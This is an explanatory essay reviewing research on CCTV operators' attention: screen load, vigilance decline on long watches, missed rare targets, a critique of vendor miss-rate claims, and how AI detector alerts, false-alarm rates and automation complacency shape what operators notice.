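Published advice is usually less strict. Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar (2012), in *Human Factors of CCTV*, found that most sources gave a maximum of 16 pictures per operator. One set of field experiments led to a limit of nine pictures with a lot of movement, or 16 with little. The same experiments led to the advice that an operator who must detect targets reliably should concentrate on one active screen and leave the others blank until an alarm or event activates them. Schreibers and colleagues concluded that the literature offered many considerations but no hard evidence on questions such as how many screens to use.

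They also describe a trial in which ten operators checked road cameras for objects on the hard shoulder. The operators detected objects more reliably when they looked at one picture at a time than at four together, but they worked somewhat more slowly. The slower method suits a search for stationary objects, but it would work much less well for a street robbery, because the robber might be gone before the right picture came up.

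### How much there is to see

The number of screens may be the wrong measure of an operator's load, because a crowded station concourse contains far more to look at than an empty corridor. In *On the Factors Causing Processing Difficulty of Multiple-Scene Displays*, Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2017) separated the number of scenes from the amount of visual information in them.

The researchers used a task in which two versions of a display alternate, with a short blank in between. One item, such as a van or a chimney, appears in only one version, and people have to find it. The blank hides the flicker that would otherwise reveal the change. In the first of five experiments, 15 students searched displays of one, four or nine photographs of city centres. Each version of the display lasted half a second and each blank a quarter of a second. The researchers stopped each trial after four and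 a half minutes, because in earlier tests some changes among nine photographs had gone unnoticed for more than five minutes.

People took longer to find changes when there were more photographs. The second experiment showed that the total amount of visual information accounted for this, whether it was in one scene or spread over several. In the third experiment, it made no difference whether the four quarters of a display came from the same scene or from different ones, so people apparently had no special difficulty looking at separate places at once.

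In the other two experiments, people who knew which photograph would change did as well as if it had been the only one on the screen. The importance of the changed object also mattered a great deal, as people found a missing object of central interest among nine photographs faster than one of marginal interest among four.

If the same is true of live video, a limit of 16 screens is too high for busy streets and lower than necessary for locked storerooms. A control room could also reduce an operator's load without removing screens, for example by moving a camera so that it no longer shows a busy road behind the fence it is meant to cover. A tip about which camera to watch could help more than reducing the number of monitors.

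The experiments measured how quickly people found changes in still photographs, and the blanks hid the moment of change, as a switch between cameras does. The results therefore apply most directly to operators who switch between cameras, and are a less certain guide to how many live pictures somebody can watch continuously.

The amount of information and the number of screens matter partly because operators must choose which picture to watch. In another experiment by Howard's team, also described by Stainer and colleagues, people watched four CCTV clips at once and pushed a joystick forward when they thought an incident was likely. They looked at whichever clip seemed most suspicious. This is a sensible way to divide attention, but a mildly suspicious event gets less of it when something worse is happening on another screen.

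### Simulated control rooms

Researchers at Université Laval in Quebec built a simulator to test people in more realistic conditions than a single film or a display of photographs. Participants sit at workstations facing a large video wall that shows six of eight cameras at a time. They have to switch between cameras, watch for incidents described in a briefing and report anything else that seems serious. The video is animated, so the researchers can stage fires and fights and know exactly when each one starts.

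Rousseau (2021), in *Examen de l’impact de la division du travail sur la performance*, used the simulator to compare people working alone with people working in pairs. Participants watched four eight-minute scenarios set in a busy part of Quebec City during a public event, with 21 incidents in total. The 129 people who worked alone correctly reported an average of 4.3 incidents, or 20 per cent. The 27 pairs averaged 5.4, or 26 per cent.

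The low detection rate of 20 per cent may understate how many incidents people saw, because a detection counted only if they chose the right camera, rated the severity of the incident, picked the right category from a list of 49 and sent the report no later than five seconds after the incident ended. Someone who saw a fight but filed it under the wrong category was given both a miss and a false alarm. Two of the eight cameras were always missing from the video wall, so some incidents must also have begun out of sight. The participants were recruited on campus, had about half an hour of training and did not have to be operators.

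More than 40 per cent of all reports were false alarms, and a quarter of these were for loitering. Rousseau thinks the animated characters moved unnaturally, which made those who were just standing around look suspicious. Real footage would not have this problem. Correct reports took about 36 seconds on average, which would be fast enough for a growing crowd but slow for a stabbing.

The pairs did better than the individuals, but by less than one might expect. If two people each had a 20 per cent chance of reporting any given incident and worked independently, at least one of them would report it about 37 per cent of the time:

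1 − (1 − 0.204)² ≈ 0.37

The pairs reached only 26 per cent. Some incidents were probably easier to spot than others, so both members of a pair would tend to catch the same ones, which would lower the expected figure. The pairs also had to share control of the video wall and were told to divide the work. In 14 pairs, each person took four of the cameras. In the other 13, one person looked for the incidents on a separate list in the software while the other looked for anything else that seemed serious. In both arrangements, both people also watched for the incidents named in the briefing. The two arrangements produced almost the same number of detections. Dividing the work reduces duplicate checking, but it also leaves fewer chances to notice what a partner has missed.

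Working in pairs may not have caused even this improvement. The individuals had taken part in an earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to work alone or with a partner. The difference was statistically significant when Rousseau combined all the pairs (p = 0.015), but fell just short of significance when she compared the individuals with the two kinds of pair separately (p = 0.053).

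Pairs also answered more of the true-or-false questions about the scenarios correctly (80 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for individuals), but a pair got credit if either member was right. Under that rule, two people who answered independently and were each right 59 per cent of the time would score about 83 per cent, so this result is no evidence that working together improved anyone's understanding.

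Another study in the same research programme, *Priority or parity?* (Hodgetts, Chamberland and colleagues, 2018), found that most of its participants, who were untrained, looked at some scenes more than others, usually without realising it. Those who gave every screen roughly equal time detected more incidents, perhaps because they left each camera unwatched for shorter periods.

This seems to conflict with what the two Dundee operators did, since they concentrated on a few places and ignored the wall. Their local knowledge may explain the difference. Someone new to a simulated city cannot predict where incidents will happen, so favouring some screens is mostly guesswork. An operator who knows which nightclub has fights on Saturdays has good reason to watch it. To find out whether that knowledge makes up for incidents missed elsewhere, researchers would need to test experienced operators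 on footage of streets they know, with incidents in both likely and unlikely places.

Looking at more screens may not be enough. The Laval researchers developed software called Scantracker, which follows a person's gaze and warns them when they have neglected a camera or stared at one for too long. Marois, Lafond and Tremblay (2026), in *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance*, report that in a 2018 simulation it made people's visual searches faster but did not increase the number of incidents they detected. People may have looked where the software directed them and still failed to notice what was there.

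In the same paper, Marois and colleagues studied ten security operators at Quebec City's airport, which gives some idea of how far the simulator differs from a real control room. The operators had a wall of 60 cameras and also answered calls and wrote reports. They rated their workload at between 2 and 3 out of 10, compared with just over 5 for participants in earlier simulator studies. The researchers did not measure how many incidents the operators detected.

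The simulator presents incidents far more often than most operators see them. Rousseau's participants had 21 in 32 minutes, or about one every minute and a half. Marois and colleagues cite an estimate that an operator in a local police station might encounter one critical incident every four days.

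## Long watches and rare events

An operator who sees one critical incident every four days must watch for very long periods and has little reason to expect an incident at any given moment. Long watches and rare events each cause misses that are not inattentional blindness. Researchers can separate the two causes by varying test length and target frequency independently, for example by including many targets in a two-hour test or very few in a ten-minute one.

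### Mackworth's clock

Armed forces noticed the effect of long watches before psychologists did. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) traces the problem to combat in the Second World War, when British radar observers on patrol over the Bay of Biscay increasingly missed the blips that marked enemy submarines.

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth used a device like a clock to test how well people notice rare events. Its pointer moved around the dial in regular steps, and observers had to report the occasional longer jump. Russell writes in *The Human Ceiling*, a white paper from the video-analysis company Ambient AI, that people detected fewer jumps as the two-hour watch went on, and that this decline, called the vigilance decrement, became pronounced after about half an hour.

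Mackworth's observers had nothing to do but watch one dial, and they knew exactly what they were looking for, so their misses weren't inattentional blindness. Removing a distracting task would not have helped them, because they had none. Viewers missed the gorilla less than a minute into the film, before anyone could have tired, so a shorter watch would not have helped them.

### Why detection falls

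The oldest of the main explanations is that concentrating uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Some researchers objected that vigilance tasks are too dull to exhaust anyone, and proposed that people stop thinking about the task and respond mindlessly. Grier (2003) concluded that effortful attention describes the task better than mindlessness does. If this is right, an operator watching an empty car park is working hard, even though the job looks easy.

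Hodgetts and colleagues describe two other explanations. One is that people get used to the goal of watching, so it gradually affects them less. If so, a brief interruption should help even if it gives them hardly any rest, because they have to take up the goal again afterwards. The other is that tired people save their effort for something more worthwhile. They could still do the task well but are less inclined to, so a bonus offered late in the watch should restore their performance.

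These predictions are hard to tell apart in practice. A ten-minute break might restore an operator's resources, renew the goal or make the job seem worth the effort again, so a break's success doesn't show which explanation is correct. More than one may be. For a manager, the difference matters mainly when choosing between rest, which takes staff time, and a short change of task, which takes much less but draws the operator's eyes off the screens.

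Researchers also disagree about whether people become worse at telling signals from non-signals during a watch (a loss of sensitivity) or just become more reluctant to report signals. Hodgetts and colleagues cite the view that fatigue lowers sensitivity. In a 1983 experiment, Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Jiang found that sensitivity fell quickly when the images were degraded, which is a concern for anyone watching poor night-time footage. More recently, Thomson and colleagues attributed much of the decline in performance to greater reluctance to report signals.

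Part of the difficulty is that false alarms in these tasks are so rare that there is almost no room for them to fall. Suppose an observer has a true d′ of 4 throughout a watch, but becomes more cautious, so that the hit rate falls from 93 to 69 per cent. Over 200 non-signals, the expected number of false alarms falls from about one to almost none. A common adjustment for a rate of zero is to count half a false alarm, or 0.25 per cent. The estimates of d′ are then:

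Early in the watch: z(0.93) − z(0.005) ≈ 1.5 + 2.6 = 4.1

Late in the watch: z(0.69) − z(0.0025) ≈ 0.5 + 2.8 = 3.3

The observer seems to have lost sensitivity, but all that changed was the criterion.

### Time on watch and real video

Most evidence for the decrement comes from tasks as simple as Mackworth's. A 1970s report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, cites a critic named Elliott, who noted that studies closely simulating radar and sonar search had never found this kind of decline. Performance sometimes declined slowly during a two-hour watch, but more often it did not. However, complexity alone does not prevent a decline. In simulated four-hour drone missions, performance began to fall after 15 minutes and levelled off by 45 minutes.

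The most relevant evidence comes from South African research. *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015) tested 42 full-time operators and 31 novices, who were asked to report four types of target behaviour while watching a 90-minute video based on asset-protection footage from heavy industry. The operators as a whole showed no vigilance decrement, but their results differed by the kind of surveillance they did at work. The generalists' performance declined, as did the novices', while the specialists kept up their performance for an hour and then improved.

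This is some of the best evidence that suitable experience can protect people against the effects of a long watch, though the reason is still unclear. The specialists may have learned to pace themselves, or people who can tolerate long watches may be more likely to stay in specialist jobs. The groups were also fairly small, so the late improvement may not be reliable.

Overall, the 73 people detected only half of the target behaviours, and they often raised false alarms. Caution about reporting targets would explain the misses but not the false alarms, so many of these people probably had trouble telling a target behaviour from ordinary work. They would have that trouble from the start of the watch, so shortening the watch would do little to help.

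In a separate analysis of the same people, *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, Donald and Donald (2014) looked for outward signs that participants had disengaged from the task. Almost a quarter disengaged in the first 30 minutes, while a third never showed signs of it. Most moved in and out of the task, apparently to cope with its demands. Those who disengaged more tended to detect less.

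A smooth average decline can hide large differences between people. One operator may watch steadily for an hour and a half while another loses focus after ten minutes and later regains it. The link between disengaging and missing targets does not show that disengaging caused the misses, since people who find the targets hard to see may also give up more readily. But the link fits deliberate rationing of effort at least as well as a steady loss of capacity.

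Longer viewing did not always lead to more misses in the video experiments. People who watched the alley footage for 43 minutes missed the woman carrying the parcel or wearing the pirate costume about as often as those who watched for two minutes. An argument that broke out just before she appeared may have regained the attention of viewers who had stopped concentrating.

Operators also tire over a whole shift, which is separate from a decline over half an hour. Hodgetts and colleagues report that people are least efficient between about 1 a.m. and 7 a.m., and that they tire sooner when they start work during those hours. Russell cites a study by Folkard and Lombardi in which the risk of injuries and other incidents was about 28 per cent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts, and 27.5 per cent higher on 12-hour shifts than on eight-hour ones. Those figures cover accidents at work,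 not missed events on video. Still, an operator on a fourth night in a row probably needs sleep more than a short break from the screens.

### The claim that operators miss 95 per cent

Companies that sell video-analysis software often make a much stronger claim, usually that operators miss up to 45 per cent of screen activity after 12 minutes and up to 95 per cent after 22. Avigilon's *Enhancing Human Attention Span With Self-Learning Video Analytics* (2023) says that guards miss up to 95 per cent of all activity after 20 minutes. *Two-speed brains explain CCTV blindness*, a column in the trade magazine Security Buyer, puts the figure at over 90 per cent after 20 minutes and attributes it to unnamed research from "several years ago".

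Avigilon does name a source, a 1999 guide to school security technology by Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Green argues that assigning somebody to watch monitors all day is usually a poor use of staff. She refers to experiments at Sandia about 20 years earlier, in which people watched one or more monitors for several hours a day, looking for particular events. After only 20 minutes, she writes, most people's attention "has degenerated to well below acceptable levels".

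Green gives no miss rate, and she doesn't say how many people took part in the experiments or what level of attention would have been acceptable. The 20 minutes in Avigilon's claim therefore comes from her guide, but the 95 per cent does not. Russell says that *National Preparedness* (2002), testimony from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, repeated Green's statement almost word for word, also without a percentage.

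Russell rejects the figures of 45 and 95 per cent because they have no traceable source. His employer sells software that is supposed to relieve operators of continuous watching, so he had good reason to keep a statistic that made them look incapable of it. Donald, in *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*, mentions a similar trade claim from 2001, that operators' attention drifts after 15 minutes. She calls it anecdotal and points out that nobody had linked it to how much operators detect.

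The 90-minute video test gives a rough check on the larger figure. Assume that the target behaviours were spread evenly through the video, and that people caught every one in the first 22 minutes and 5 per cent after that. They would have detected this share overall:

(22 + 0.05 × 68) ÷ 90 ≈ 28 per cent

The participants detected 50 per cent, even though they were far from perfect at the start. The words "up to" make the trade claim hard to disprove, since any smaller loss is consistent with it. What counts as activity is also unclear, and an operator who ignores 95 per cent of the people walking through a station may be doing the job properly.

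No study cited in these sources supports the claim, and it should not be used to set shift lengths or justify buying software. The more modest finding that detection falls within the first half hour or so on many monitoring tasks is sound. How far it falls depends on the task and the person.

### Searching for things that are hardly ever there

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for targets in images resembling X-rays of baggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one. When only 1 per cent of the images did, they missed 30 per cent, an increase known as the prevalence effect.

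Missing a target in screening differs from the vigilance decrement in how long the target can be seen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signal in most vigilance experiments is gone in a moment, whereas a screening image stays in view until the searcher decides to move on, so a baggage screener who misses a gun could have kept looking.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading explanation, in which people searching a bag use one threshold to decide whether each item they examine is a target and another to decide when to stop looking. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up sooner. Most bags contain no target, so stopping early usually does no harm, and people get little warning that they are searching too quickly.

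Eye tracking supports the second part of this explanation. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare. People can miss a target because they never look at it or because they look at it and reject it. Slowing them down could help with the first kind of miss, but they may need a reason to lower their criterion for reporting a target before they make fewer misses of the second kind.

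Some of the effect could also come from habit. A person who has pressed the "nothing there" button a hundred times may press it again before realising they have just seen a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that habit accounts for the prevalence effect in some circumstances, but later experiments that let people correct their answers show it is not the whole explanation.

Wolfe and his colleagues also tested people with several kinds of target, some much rarer than others. Half of the trials contained a target of some kind, so people had good reason to search properly rather than habitually answer "no". They still missed 52 per cent of the rarest targets. Similarly, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that when people searched for several targets at once, they did better with the targets that appeared more often.

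This result is important for busy control rooms. An operator in a town centre may deal with shoplifters and drunks all evening, but this may only keep the operator ready for similar incidents. It may not prepare them for a man carrying a rifle, who would be as rare there as in an empty warehouse.

### Screeners and phone players

Training does not stop professional searchers from missing more targets when targets are rare, even though they know that a miss could be serious. Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners as part of the screeners' final assessment. In the first three blocks of simulated bags, no more than 5 per cent contained a threat. In the fourth block, half did, and the screeners detected a larger share of the threats. They also received feedback only in the fourth block, which may have contributed to the improvement, but the result is consistent with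 the laboratory studies.

Real threats are much rarer than the ones in that test. *Characterizing Human Performance* (Speed, Wheeler and colleagues, 2021) reports that one in 200,000 bags that US airport staff screened in 2018 contained a gun. No laboratory can show people enough bags to study a target that rare.

Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. The data covered millions of searches, enough to measure how often players found items that almost never appeared. Players were very bad at finding them. Detection fell logarithmically with frequency, so each tenfold drop, whether from one bag in 10 to one in 100 or from one in 100 to one in 1,000, reduced the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. Frequency accounted for 92 per cent of the variation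 in detection rates (adjusted R² = 0.92).

People playing a phone game lose only points when they miss a bomb, so their miss rates may not apply to paid staff. The relationship between rarity and misses is more informative. The results show no sign of a point beyond which making a target rarer stops mattering, and they suggest that a test with a target in one image out of 20 will overstate people's ability to find something that turns up once a year.

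In most research on vigilance, signals are far more frequent than critical incidents are in control-room work. Grier notes that 2 to 5 per cent of the events in a typical laboratory task are signals. If a control-room operator looks at a new picture every five seconds through an eight-hour shift and meets one critical incident every four shifts, the rate is one incident in about 23,000 looks, or 0.004 per cent.

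### Rare hazards in moving scenes

People can search a still baggage image for as long as they like, but an incident on live video may be over in seconds. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) tested whether rarity also matters when people only glimpse a moving scene. They showed drivers dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and asked after each one whether it contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly.

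Each of the first four experiments had 16 participants, who did one session in which 50 per cent of the clips contained a hazard and another in which 4 per cent did. The fifth had 32 participants and used hazard rates of 10 per cent and 1 per cent.

| Feedback and other conditions | Hazards missed when rarer | Hazards missed when more common |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip | 39.7% (at 4% prevalence) | 18.2% (at 50%) |
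| No feedback after clips | 26.6% (at 4%) | 23.6% (at 50%) |
| Feedback only after a missed hazard | 25.6% (at 4%) | 16.1% (at 50%) |
| Feedback, with a chance to correct each answer | 34.1% (at 4%) | 18.0% (at 50%) |
| Feedback, with lower prevalence | 56.9% (at 1%) | 36.6% (at 10%) |

Every clip lasted the same time whatever participants did, so they could not stop searching early. Their criterion for reporting a hazard must therefore explain most of the difference. In the first experiment, participants were much less willing to report a hazard when hazards were rare (c rose from 0.24 to 0.99), and false alarms fell from 8.6 to 1.4 per cent. They could tell hazards from ordinary traffic about equally well in both sessions, and sensitivity did not change significantly (d′ was 2.31 when hazards were common and 2.53 when they were rare).

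Rarity and inattentional blindness differ most clearly in why people miss things. The dashcam viewers had no other task and were looking for hazards. They took in the evidence, but when hazards were rare they set a higher standard for acting on it. Inattention seems to leave most people with little usable perception of the object, so persuading them to report more readily would help less.

Raising the criterion is not irrational. Someone who wants to give as many correct answers as possible should report a hazard only when a hazard is more likely than not. In the standard model, where p is the share of clips with a hazard, the best criterion is:

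c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

When half of the clips contain a hazard, the formula gives a criterion of zero. When 4 per cent do and d′ is 2.53, it gives ln(24) ÷ 2.53, or about 1.26, and a person who used that criterion would miss half of the hazards. The participants were therefore more willing to report a hazard than a person following the formula would be.

The formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, the term inside the logarithm becomes (1 − p)F ÷ pM. At 4 per cent prevalence, a miss would have to be 24 times as harmful as a false alarm to bring the best criterion back to zero. An overlooked stabbing is surely worse than 24 unnecessary glances at a recording, but perhaps not worse than 24 unnecessary armed responses. Reprimanding operators for wasting police time in effect raises F, so they will probably miss more incidents.

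In the fifth experiment, the researchers told half of the participants about the prevalence effect and asked them to look out for the rare hazards. The warning made no significant difference. A modest benefit could have gone undetected, because each group had 16 people and the 1 per cent session had only five hazards, but a warning during training is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

Feedback mattered much more. Without it, the difference between rare and common hazards was small enough to be due to chance. Caruso and colleagues found the same tendency when they combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. On average, criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, and rose further when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Sensitivity hardly changed (a difference of 0.13 standard deviations, 95 per cent confidence interval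 −0.11 to 0.37).

The direction of the effect is not in much doubt, but the true shift may be smaller than 1.8 because small studies reported the largest effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues also could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the rest lacked the necessary data.

Laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate how often people miss rare targets, since many real searchers get little or no feedback. In control rooms, feedback is lopsided. An operator who sends a guard to a fence hears about it if the guard finds a fox, but perhaps nobody ever finds out when an operator overlooks an intruder who takes nothing. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers are in a similar position and that noticing their own false alarms may make them less likely to respond to real hazards.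 None of their experiments gave feedback only on false alarms, so this remains a guess, but it is worth testing with operators.

### Sandia's perimeter study

Speed and colleagues tried to study rarity in a task much closer to surveillance. They began with a simple search for a letter T among Ls. Each person did 1,000 trials over about two hours. Depending on the condition, a T appeared on 500 trials, 100 trials, ten trials or only the last trial. Detection varied with prevalence roughly as they expected.

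They then applied the same four rates to a simulated site with an alarmed perimeter. For each alarm, participants could see video of the five seconds before and after it, a live view, and a map showing the sector. Most alarms came from birds, other animals or the weather, and participants had to decide whether each one was caused by an attack.

The researchers wanted security professionals for the experiment but could recruit only from Sandia's general staff, and just 12 people took part. If each person did one condition, as in the letter search, each condition had about three people. The attackers were also too easy to spot, so there were few misses to compare. Participants still showed the expected response bias, leaning further towards "no threat" when attacks were rare. This agrees with the dashcam results but is only weak evidence for them. The study is more useful for showing how hard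 it is to make such a test both realistic and informative.

### When a rare threat appears during another task

In a control room, a rare event may well occur while the operator is busy with something else. Judith Gelernter of Carnegie Mellon University combined rarity and distraction in the simulation in which people categorising hats missed someone brandishing a knife. The university's *Carnegie Mellon Study Suggests Repetition of Rare Events Could Reduce Screening Mistakes* (2013) describes the study.

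Gelernter gave 108 people half an hour of training in recognising threats, then two hours of simulated surveillance. Ten views of the inside of a building rotated through the four quarters of a screen, each shown for a minute at a time. Participants spent most of their time counting and categorising people's hats, but they also had to click the mouse to call the police if they saw a threat. Gelernter randomly divided them into three groups of 36 and showed the groups two, nine or 25 threats.

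The group with two threats missed about 45 per cent of them, and the group with 25 missed 25 per cent. The 45 per cent figure is less certain because it rests on only 72 chances to detect a threat (36 people with two threats each), compared with 900 in the other group. Treating each chance as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 34 to 57 per cent. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, although the two threats in the first group may have been harder to spot than the average of the 25.

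The university presents these misses as inattentional blindness. Counting hats was the kind of primary task that causes it, but the threats were not unexpected in the usual sense. Participants had just learned what to look for, and a threat appeared about every five minutes for those in the third group. With four pictures on the screen, some participants must also have been looking at a hat in one picture when the knife appeared in another.

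All three groups counted hats, so the number of threats must explain why one did better than another, but it could have worked in more than one way. People who saw 25 threats may have lowered their criterion, as the dashcam viewers did. They also had more practice at recognising threats. Or they may have decided that threats were a large part of the job and paid less attention to the hats, in which case frequent threats helped by reducing inattention to the threats themselves. A false-alarm rate would help to identify a change in criterion, and the accuracy of the hat counts would show whether people had neglected the hats.

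The experiment also had no group that watched without counting hats. People missed 25 per cent of threats even when threats were common, which could be due to the counting, the four pictures or threats that were hard to recognise. To separate the effects of rarity and inattention, researchers would need four groups, with few or many threats and with or without hats to count. If rarity increases misses mainly by raising people's criterion for reporting a threat, the increase should be about as large in the groups without hats. If it works mainly by letting the counting take up more of their attention, rarity should make little difference in those groups.

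## How AI alerts change what operators notice

A detector should help with rare events and divided attention. It doesn't tire, it can analyse every camera at once, and its alerts show the operator where to look. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras but only a few dozen video operators, according to *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the Comité d'évaluation's official report on a trial of video-analysis software around the 2024 Olympics.

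An operator who uses a detector has to judge its alerts. Operators may ignore alerts because most are false. They may also stop checking the video themselves because the software usually works.

### From camera to response

Gun detection software in American schools labels each object in a video frame as, for example, a dog, a person or a possible gun, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains what happens next with a detector from Omnilert, a Virginia company. The software estimates the likelihood of a threat, and if the estimate reaches a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the picture. They can forward the alert to the school's security staff, who decide whether to call the police.

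A real gun can go unreported because of a failure at any step, but the operator's attention matters only at some of them:

| Step | What can go wrong | Does the operator's attention play a part? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The gun is out of view, or the picture is too dark | No |
| Detector | The software gives the gun a low score | No |
| Threshold | The score falls just short of the level that triggers an alert | No |
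| Operator | The operator doesn't notice the alert, leaves it for later or wrongly rejects it | Often |
| Response | The message arrives late, reaches the wrong person or leaves something out | Sometimes |

An operator watching a fight might not notice an alert box in the corner of the screen. That would be inattentional blindness if the operator was not expecting an alert, and a larger box or a sound might prevent it. Another operator might notice the box but leave it for ten minutes because the last 50 alerts were false alarms set off by umbrellas. A louder sound would do little for that operator, who needs fewer false alarms or a reason to open alerts despite them.

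Some review centres have removed live watching altogether. ZeroEyes, another American company, told Undark that the screens in its operations centre stay blank until the software identifies a gun. With no live video to distract them, reviewers are unlikely to overlook an alert, but they cannot notice an event that doesn't trigger one. Blank screens may also leave reviewers unready to respond. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, cite evidence that people perform worse when they have too little to do.

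### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector will produce mostly false alerts if the events it looks for are rare enough. Alert precision, the share of alerts that point to a real event, depends on three quantities. If R is the number of real events a year, h is the share of them that the detector catches and N is the number of false alerts a year, then:

alert precision = hR ÷ (hR + N)

Suppose a site has 200 cameras and one real event a year, such as an armed intruder. The detector catches 95 per cent of real events and raises one false alert per camera every ten days. These values are invented, but they describe software that many managers would be happy to buy. The site gets 200 × 365 ÷ 10 = 7,300 false alerts a year, and its alert precision is:

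0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 7,300) ≈ 0.013 per cent

Only about one alert in 7,700 is real. If five operators share the work equally, each opens four false alerts a day and sees a real one about once every five years.

A manager could reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but the detector would then miss more real events. The next table shows how this might work at the same site. Its detection and false-alert rates are again invented, since the exact trade-off varies by detector.

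| Threshold | Real events detected | False alerts per camera | False alerts a year at the site | Alert precision | Average time between missed events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | One a day | 73,000 | 0.0014% | 100 years |
| Medium | 95% | One every 10 days | 7,300 | 0.013% | 20 years |
| High | 80% | One every 100 days | 730 | 0.11% | 5 years |
| Very high | 50% | One every 1,000 days | 73 | 0.68% | 2 years |

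Raising the threshold from medium to very high removes 99 per cent of the false alerts, but more than 99 per cent of the remaining alerts are still false. The detector also goes from missing one in 20 real events to missing half of them. For half of the alerts to be real at a detection rate of 95 per cent, each camera could raise only one false alert about every 210 years. Adjusting the threshold is unlikely to achieve that, so it would take a much better detector or a second check that catches different mistakes.

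Alert precision also depends on how often the event happens at a site. If the same detector looked for trespassers at a depot that had one a day, it would catch about 347 a year, and alert precision would rise to 4.5 per cent. A precision figure from somewhere else can therefore mislead a manager, especially if it comes from a test in which actors carried guns past the camera every few minutes.

A detector with low alert precision can still be useful. At this site, it reduces the operators' daily work from watching 4,800 hours of video to checking 20 pictures, which would take ten minutes at half a minute each. The larger problem is how operators respond to the one real alert after they have opened thousands of false ones.

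### Ignoring alerts

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned people that they would receive an electric shock, then cancelled the threat. When he warned them again, they showed weaker physical signs of fear, which suggests that a false alarm makes the next warning less frightening. But his participants could only wait for the shock, whereas an operator has to choose whether to act.

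James Bliss and his colleagues (1995) tested that kind of choice. People worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, and they knew roughly what share of the alarms were real. About nine in ten people responded to roughly that share, so if half of the alarms were real, they answered about half. The experiment shows that people can ignore an alarm they have heard. Operators who responded the same way to alerts with a precision of 0.013 per cent would answer almost none, though it would be rash to extend the result that far.

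False alerts may also do more harm than missed events. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007) asked 32 students to do a tracking task while monitoring a system for faults with the help of warning software. Software prone to false alarms harmed their overall performance more than software prone to missing faults. The false alarms made the students respond less well to warnings and made them less willing to rely on the software when it gave no warning. Missed faults seemed to cause only the second problem.

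False alerts do not always have this effect. In 2009 Wickens and other colleagues examined 495 warnings of possible mid-air collisions from US air traffic control centres, 45 per cent of which were false. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false ones, but the researchers found no sign that they were ignoring true alerts or responding late. Many controllers had redirected the aircraft before the alert came. They were following the traffic themselves and could judge a warning against what they knew, which is much harder for an operator who has not been watching the camera. In addition, more than half of the controllers' alerts were true, compared with one in thousands at the example site.

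In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) write that people usually begin by assuming that automation is perfect, then quickly lose trust in it after any mistake. They describe a system on F-16 fighters that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. One pilot said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Its designers therefore made it wait until a pilot would already have reacted, so that it rarely interferes without good reason. The system has since saved 13 pilots. A surveillance detector could also wait for clearer evidence before raising an alert, but waiting would delay help.

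Distrust overlaps with the prevalence effect, because a real event is rare among the alerts as well as on the cameras. Suppose an operator at the example site can tell real alerts from false ones very well, with a d′ of 3. The formula for the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes then gives:

c = ln(7,300 ÷ 0.95) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.0

An operator with that criterion would make almost no unnecessary calls to the police but would reject about 93 per cent of the real alerts. With a neutral criterion of zero, the same operator would confirm 93 per cent of the real alerts but make about 490 unnecessary calls to the police a year.

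Neither result is acceptable at most sites. Telling operators to take every alert seriously moves them towards the neutral criterion, and the police will probably object to the extra calls. It is better to let operators who are unsure take a smaller step than calling the police, such as replaying the recording or asking a guard to look.

### Checking less

Operators who trust a detector can make the opposite mistake. Automation complacency means checking a process less because software that usually works is handling it. In the best-known experiment on this, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had participants in a simple flight simulation steer to keep a target centred, manage the fuel and monitor the aircraft's systems, all at the same time. Software handled the monitoring, and participants had to step in when it failed to deal with a fault.

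Some participants used software that was equally reliable throughout, while others used software that switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes. The first group noticed about 33 per cent of the software's failures, compared with 82 per cent for the second. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes, so people seem to need some experience of consistent software before they stop checking it.

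In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very well regardless of how the software behaved. Complacency therefore seems to depend on competition for attention. An operator who only supervises a detector may do it carefully, but one who also answers the telephone, writes reports and follows shoplifters has good reason to leave the quiet cameras to the software.

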